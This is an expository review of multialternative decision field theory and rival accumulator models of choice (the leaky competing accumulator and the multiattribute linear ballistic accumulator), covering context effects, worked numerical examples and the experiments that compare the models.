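In *Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice*, Usher and McClelland (2004) accepted most of the theory, including shifting attention and gradual decay. They objected to its use of inhibition and proposed a rival model, the leaky competing accumulator, in which all options inhibit one another equally and an option in a negative state has no effect on the others.

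They first objected to negative preference states. A nerve cell cannot fire at a rate below zero, and in many network models a unit that falls below zero sends nothing to the others. The attraction effect in MDFT requires the decoy's negative state to pass through its links. Otherwise, the mean preference states of A and B in the worked example would both settle at about 4.1, and A would gain no advantage.

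Usher and McClelland also expected MDFT to oscillate when there are many similar options, as an earlier model of word recognition by McClelland and Rumelhart had. When that model let words pass negative states to one another, a few active words pushed all the others below zero. The suppressed words then excited one another, became active together and suppressed one another again, until the differences between them were lost. A defender of MDFT could treat zero as a resting level and a negative state as activity below it, which removes the impossible firing rates but not the risk of oscillation. The three basic effects involve too few options to test this risk.

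The second objection was that Roe and colleagues said inhibition falls with distance but gave no formula, so they could set each link separately. In the fixed-time calculations, the link from A to the middle car is 0.025, the same as the link to A2 or the decoy, although the middle car is much further from A. This freedom lets a modeller reproduce many results. For example, Simonson and Tversky reported in 1992 that a middle option sometimes takes more from one extreme than from the other, and Roe and colleagues matched this by weakening a single link from 0.025 to 0.01. Usher and McClelland doubted that a fixed formula could give all three effects at realistic sizes, because the similarity effect needs weak inhibition between close options and the compromise effect needs strong inhibition between more distant ones. They did not regard the point as conclusive. In the threshold simulations,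 the links to the middle car were weaker than those between similar cars (0.05 against 0.09), and the compromise effect was still large.

Usher and McClelland also thought the model's compromise effect was too small. The middle car's share was 37%, only about 4 points above an even three-way split. Their own model gave an effect of about 10 points, which they considered closer to Simonson's results. In the threshold simulation by Roe and colleagues, however, the middle car's share was 48%, about 15 points above an even split. Usher and McClelland also proposed a more useful test, which targets the correlations themselves. When a person picks A, one of the two extreme options, the experimenter immediately says that A is unavailable and asks for another quick choice. The person should choose B, the other extreme, if preferences for the extremes rise and fall together, but the middle option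 if people simply dislike extremes.

### The revised distance function

Tsetsos, Usher and Chater extended the criticism in *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice* (2010), which analysed MDFT and its rival in detail on all three effects. Hotaling, Busemeyer and Li replied the same year, and the exchange was partly about stability. At each step, before new valences are added, the gap between A and the decoy shrinks to 0.94 + 0.025 = 0.965 of its size. If the two numbers add up to more than 1, the gap grows instead. A decoy that noise has put well ahead of A can then pull further ahead, and the person ends up choosing a car that is worse on both attributes.

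The links in the 2001 threshold simulations were strong enough for such runaway growth, but a choice ends the process before the gap can grow indefinitely. In *Postscript*, Usher, Tsetsos and Chater (2010) agreed with Hotaling and his co-authors that a threshold makes the model more stable and less likely to violate dominance. They also granted that the theory, as it then stood, captured most of the existing data on preference reversals.

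The reply also supplied the missing distance function. It separates two directions in which options can differ. Along the indifference direction, an option gets better on one attribute and worse on the other, so its overall appeal stays the same. Along the dominance direction, it gets better or worse on both. A step in the dominance direction counts for more. Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp (2014), in *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models*, write the feedback matrix that follows from this idea as:

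S = I − φ₂ × exp(−φ₁ × D²)

D is the distance between two options, φ₁ sets how fast inhibition falls with distance, and φ₂ sets the decay. The table shows the formula's results for the cars when φ₁ is 0.2, φ₂ is 0.06 and a step in the dominance direction counts three times. These values are only for illustration.

| Option | Ordinary distance from A | Revised distance from A | Strength of link to A |
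|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.059 |
| Middle car | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.040 |
| Decoy | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0.024 |
| B | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.012 |

On the ordinary measure, the decoy is closer to A than the middle car is, so it should have the stronger link. The revised measure reverses the order, so a strong link to the middle car is no longer anomalous. With these links, the model still produces the attraction effect, since A's long-run mean is about 8.4 and B's is 3.5. The formula also keeps the gap between two options from growing without limit, because no link can be stronger than the decay. The conflict between similarity and compromise remains, because A2 is still the closest car to A and has the strongest link, so inhibition is strongest where it most weakens the similarity effect.

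Berkowitsch and colleagues extended the function to more than two attributes and to attributes of unequal importance, because they wanted to estimate the model's parameters from people's choices. They knew of no earlier study that had estimated MDFT's parameters this way. Roe and colleagues had picked their parameters by hand and compared only the direction of each effect with published results. They argued that most earlier experiments had too few conditions and participants for a stricter test.

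## Rival models and the experiments that compare them

In the two main rivals to MDFT, preferences also build up until the person chooses. These models differ from MDFT in how people compare options, and neither requires stronger inhibition between similar options.

### The leaky competing accumulator

Usher and McClelland first built the leaky competing accumulator (LCA) for perceptual decisions, and in 2004 they adapted it to choices between options with several attributes. As in MDFT, attention jumps between attributes and earlier preferences decay. The models differ first in how they compare options. MDFT subtracts the other options' average rating from an option's own, so an advantage on one attribute cancels an equal disadvantage on another. In the LCA, the person compares the option with each of the others separately, and disadvantages count for more than equal advantages. An advantage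 of x adds z = ln(1 + x) to the option's evaluation, while a disadvantage of x subtracts z + z². On a scale from 0 to 1, being 0.7 ahead adds 0.53 and being 0.7 behind subtracts 0.81.

An option's input at each moment is the sum of its two comparisons plus a constant of 0.75, which keeps the average inputs above zero. In the table below, A scores 0.15 on economy and 0.85 on quality, B has these scores reversed, and the person attends to both attributes equally often.

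| Third car | Average input to A | Average input to B | Average input to third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle car (0.5, 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decoy (0.1, 0.8) | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Similar car (0.1, 0.9) | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The middle car does best because it has no large disadvantages. With the decoy present, B has two distant rivals and A has only one, so A does better. The decoy's average input is as high as B's, but people rarely choose the decoy, because A is better on both attributes.

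The similarity effect works differently. B has the lowest average input, yet it wins 37% of simulated choices, against 33% for A and 29% for the similar car. As in MDFT, B wins when attention has recently been on economy. This depends on the model forgetting earlier inputs. When Usher and McClelland gave it almost perfect memory, B's high and low inputs averaged out and its share fell to 12%.

The second difference is in how the inputs build up. Each option's activation, x, changes as follows:

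x(t + 1) = 0.94x(t) + 0.06[input − β × (sum of the rivals' activations) + noise]

The model resets any negative activation to zero and uses the same strength of inhibition, β, for every pair of options. All three context effects appear when β is between about 0.4 and 0.7.

Usher and McClelland argue for weighing disadvantages more heavily than advantages mainly because people do so in other choices. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, people who could pick either a mug or a chocolate bar split 56% to 44%, but about 90% of those who already had one refused to swap it for the other. Busemeyer and Townsend had explained such reluctance by assuming that deliberation starts with a preference for the owned object. Usher and McClelland object that this initial preference fades as the person deliberates, yet drivers in two American states kept their default type of car insurance for years.

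The strongest evidence against explaining context effects by loss aversion comes from tasks in which people have nothing to lose. In 2013, Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues found all three context effects when people judged which of three rectangles had the largest area. The effects were small. For example, people chose a rectangle 42% of the time when it was the middle option and 40% of the time when it was an extreme. The LCA could still apply if people weigh any disadvantage more heavily than an equal advantage, but the pain of losing something would not be the reason.

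### The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator

Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote removed the moment-to-moment noise in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice* (2014). In their model (MLBA), each option has an accumulator that starts at a random level and rises in a straight line, and the first to reach the threshold determines the choice. Choices vary only because the starting levels and speeds differ from one decision to the next. This simplification gives a formula for both choices and decision times, whereas MDFT and the LCA need long simulations for decisions in which the person chooses when to stop.

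The context effects come from the average speeds, which the model sets before the race begins. It compares each option with each rival and multiplies every difference by an attention weight, exp(−λ × difference). Small differences get more weight because they are harder to judge. In the example below, λ is 0.2 for advantages and 0.4 for disadvantages.

In the example of the cars rated out of ten, A scores 8 on quality and 2 on economy, B has the opposite scores, and the decoy scores 7 and 1. A is one point ahead of the decoy on each attribute, and each point has a weight of 0.82, so A gains 1.64. B's seven-point lead over the decoy on economy has a weight of 0.25 and adds 1.73, while its five-point deficit on quality has a weight of 0.14 and subtracts 0.68, so B gains 1.05. A and B each gain 1.26 from the comparison with each other. With a baseline of 5, A's average speed is 7.90 and B's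 is 7.31.

| Third car | A | B | Third car | A, curved | B, curved | Third car, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy (7, 1) | 7.90 | 7.31 | 5.07 | 8.67 | 7.20 | 4.89 |
| Similar car (9, 1) | 6.41 | 7.56 | 6.45 | 7.35 | 7.43 | 5.62 |
| Middle car (5, 5) | 7.01 | 7.01 | 6.49 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 7.05 |

The similarity effect requires advantages to count for more than disadvantages, whereas the leaky competing accumulator (LCA) model assumes the opposite. When advantages count for more, option B benefits from its large differences with both rivals, while option A gains little from being compared with a near copy of itself.

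With these settings, the middle car comes last. To produce the compromise effect, the model adds a curve that makes a balanced car worth more than an extreme one with the same total rating. The last three columns show the speeds with a strong curve (an exponent of 5). The middle car now wins, but B's lead over A in the similarity case shrinks from 1.15 to 0.08, which is tiny compared with the usual variation in speed between decisions (a standard deviation of 1). *Examining the mechanisms underlying contextual preference reversal* (Tsetsos, Chater and Usher, 2015) criticised the model for this kind of "fine balance", which small changes in the options can upset. When Trueblood and colleagues tried 3,840 combinations of settings on their own example, 348 produced all of the effects: similarity, compromise, and attraction with three kinds of decoy.

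### Other accounts

Sudeep Bhatia's associative accumulation model (2013) gives an attribute more weight when the options have more of it, so a decoy near option A draws attention to A's strong attribute. In Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart's multialternative decision by sampling model (2018), the person compares two options at a time on one attribute and counts how often each option wins. In Ian Krajbich and colleagues' attentional drift diffusion model (2010), an option gains support faster while the person is looking at it, so people tend to choose what they look at longest.

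The October 2026 version of Shubatt and Yang's paper explains the attraction effect without accumulation. A and B are hard to compare because each is better in one respect, but A is obviously better than the decoy. A person who is unsure of the cars' values therefore has clearer evidence for A. Their model accounts for about 70% of the predictable variation in choices between two options with several attributes. This seriously challenges the idea that the attraction effect requires competition during deliberation, although the test used pairs of options and so did not measure the effect itself.

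### Limiting the time to decide

MDFT predicts that the attraction and compromise effects both grow during deliberation, as the worked example with the decoy showed for the attraction effect. Jonathan Pettibone tested both predictions in 2012 by showing people consumer products for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before they chose, and both effects were larger with more time. Dhar, Nowlis and Sherman had found in 2000 that a time limit reduced the compromise effect. These results support MDFT against theories with no deliberation process, but the LCA and MLBA make the same predictions.

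The similarity effect could distinguish the models. MLBA predicts that the effect grows with time. MDFT predicts that it shrinks if both attributes matter equally, and grows if the person gives more weight to the attribute on which the dissimilar option is strong.

Trueblood and colleagues ran two experiments with 47 students each. In the first, students saw how strongly two eyewitnesses incriminated each of three suspects and picked the most likely culprit. The evidence stayed on the screen for 1, 2 or 5 seconds. In the second, they judged the areas of rectangles shown for 250, 400 or 800 milliseconds. The similarity effect grew with time in both experiments (p = .001 and p = .022). Unequal attention is unlikely to explain this. The added option was similar to one of the other two options on half the trials and to the other on the rest, so a bias that helped the dissimilar option on one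 half would have hurt it on the other.

Guessing is a more plausible explanation. On control questions with a clearly best suspect, students were right 40% of the time after one second and 61% after five seconds, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More guessing under time pressure would shrink the similarity effect in any model. Guessing explains the rectangle results less well, because students got 57% of those control questions right even at the shortest exposure. The results favour MLBA, but a version of MDFT that allowed for hurried guesses might also fit them.

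### When the first choice is unavailable

In 2008, Usher, Elhalal and McClelland ran the second-choice test that Usher and McClelland had proposed. People who picked an extreme option and then could not have it mostly switched to the middle one. This counts against MDFT, which favours a switch to the other extreme because its preferences for the two extremes are correlated.

Hotaling, Busemeyer and Li replied that a person who picks an extreme option probably cares more about its strong attribute, on which the middle option is next best. This is reasonable, but it assumes differences between people that the original explanation of the compromise effect did not need. The LCA predicts the result directly. MLBA predicts it in 62% of the settings where an extreme option was the first choice.

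People may also simply like balanced options. In another experiment by Trueblood and colleagues, 50 students chose between two suspects and picked the one with more balanced evidence 58% of the time, although the total evidence against each was the same. If people prefer balanced options in pairs, some of the middle option's popularity in choices among three does not come from correlated preferences.

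### MDFT against models without context effects

Economists and market researchers usually analyse choices with logit or probit models. Both are random utility models that differ only in the distribution of their errors. Berkowitsch and colleagues compared them with MDFT by estimating each model's parameters separately for each person. To get a formula for MDFT's choice probabilities, they assumed that people deliberate until the probabilities settle. The model then needs no threshold, but it can no longer predict decision times.

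In their first study, 30 students chose among sets of three digital cameras with five attributes. No camera was worse than another in every respect, so there were no decoys of the usual kind. MDFT fitted the choices slightly better than the other models, but it has seven parameters for such a choice, compared with their five. By the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, logit was the best model for 83% of the students and MDFT for only 3%.

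Berkowitsch and colleagues then picked 72 new choice sets for which the models' predictions differed most, and used the first group's parameters to predict the choices of another 30 students. MDFT and probit did about equally well, while logit did worse than assuming that people choose at random. Logit had looked best on the first data set, but its predictions were too extreme for the second. The sets in both experiments left little room for MDFT's account of context effects to improve its predictions.

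The second study was designed to produce those effects. In the first session, 48 students filled in missing details, such as the price of a racing bike, to make two products equally attractive. Days later, they chose among those two products and a third. Of the choices that went to the original two, the option that each effect should favour got 63% in the attraction test, 58% in the compromise test and 54% in the similarity test. The last result was not clearly above 50%, partly because rounding had spoiled half of the similarity sets.

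Before any penalty for complexity, MDFT fitted the choices of all 48 students better than logit or probit did. After the penalty, it was still the best model for 65% of them, with logit best for 25% and probit for 10%. Berkowitsch and colleagues also fitted the models to some of each student's choices and used them to predict the rest. MDFT predicted best for an average of 68% of students.

Students who showed stronger attraction effects also showed stronger compromise effects (r = .49) and weaker similarity effects (r = −.53), as Roe and colleagues had expected. The fitted version of MDFT reproduced the negative correlation but not the positive one, for which it predicted .02. The LCA also predicts this overall pattern, so the correlations cannot distinguish it from MDFT. The study also shows that people compare options with one another, which standard logit and probit models rule out by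 assumption. Berkowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model with only an attraction effect might have fitted about as well as MDFT.

### Accumulator models against one another

Trueblood and colleagues compared MDFT with MLBA on the suspect and rectangle tasks. The table shows how much of the variation in choice proportions each model explained. The suspect results use group averages, and the rectangle results average the fits to individual people. MDFT's noise level could vary between experiments, which improved its fit. The MLBA figures for the rectangle task come from a version of the model with an extra parameter for the tendency to judge tall rectangles as larger.

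| Task and effect | MLBA | MDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects, attraction | 92% | 94% |
| Suspects, similarity | 89% | 43% |
| Suspects, compromise | 94% | 47% |
| Suspects, all three together | 86% | 32% |
| Rectangles, attraction | 83% | 95% |
| Rectangles, similarity | 65% | 30% |
| Rectangles, compromise | 86% | 63% |

Multialternative decision field theory (MDFT) accounts for the attraction effect at least as well as the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator (MLBA), but it does much worse on the similarity and compromise effects. MLBA's advantage does not seem to come only from its flexibility. Trueblood and colleagues fitted both models to data from 65 students in an experiment that combined all three effects, then used the same parameters to predict the results of three separate experiments on judging criminal suspects. MLBA predicted those results more accurately than MDFT did.

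The comparison still gave MLBA an advantage that has little to do with how people deliberate. MLBA passes the ratings through a curve that can represent a general preference for balanced options, while this version of MDFT used the ratings unchanged. In one experiment, students chose, between 60% and 70% of the time, the suspect who scored 55 on both ratings. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that adding a similar curve to MDFT could improve its fit considerably. They also fitted MDFT with a fixed, long deliberation time because the threshold version would have needed too much computation. They left out the LCA for the same reason.

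How well a model does also depends on the data set, because a model that fits one pattern of effects may not fit another. In pilot versions of the combined experiment, Trueblood and colleagues found a strong similarity effect and no compromise effect, so they moved the options for different effects to different parts of the scale. Berkowitsch and colleagues had found strong attraction and compromise effects but a weak similarity effect.

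Turner, Schley and colleagues (2018), in *Competing theories of multialternative, multiattribute preferential choice*, argued that ease of calculation should not decide which models researchers keep. They used simulation to fit four models, including some with no convenient formula, to choices between consumer goods and to perceptual judgments. They then put the competing mechanisms into one large model and tested every combination. Lateral inhibition, loss aversion and comparisons between pairs of options all improved the fit. The best explanation may therefore combine parts of MDFT with parts of its rivals.

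Most of these comparisons used only choices, although the models are meant to describe deliberation. In 2019, Nathan Evans, William Holmes and Trueblood fitted MDFT, the LCA, MLBA and Bhatia's model to choices and response times from 12 published experiments. For some data sets, response times helped distinguish models that choices alone could not. This is possible because two models can predict that people choose an option equally often but at different speeds. The version of MDFT that Berkowitsch and colleagues estimated cannot be tested on response times.

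### Where people look

Eye movements show more directly which comparisons people make. In a 2014 study, Noguchi and Stewart tracked people's eyes as they chose among three options. People tended to look back and forth between two options on a single attribute, which supports the assumption in both MDFT and the LCA that people consider one attribute at a time.

The gaze evidence fits less well with MDFT's assumption that people compare an option with the average of its rivals. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an option's lead over the average of its rivals equals the average of its leads over each one. If A scores 8 and its rivals score 2 and 5, A leads their average by 4.5, and its leads of 6 and 3 also average 4.5. MDFT could therefore treat each valence as a summary of several paired comparisons. The order of those comparisons would matter more in the LCA, which does not simply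 add up large and small differences. MLBA also uses paired comparisons, but it finishes them before the race starts, so later shifts of gaze play no part in it.

### Uses outside the laboratory

Transport researchers have fitted versions of decision field theory to travellers' choices. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) used MDFT to help simulated agents balance reaching a goal with following rules. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) judged how human-like their agent's routes were by comparing them with routes that MDFT generated, so their results do not test whether people choose routes this way.
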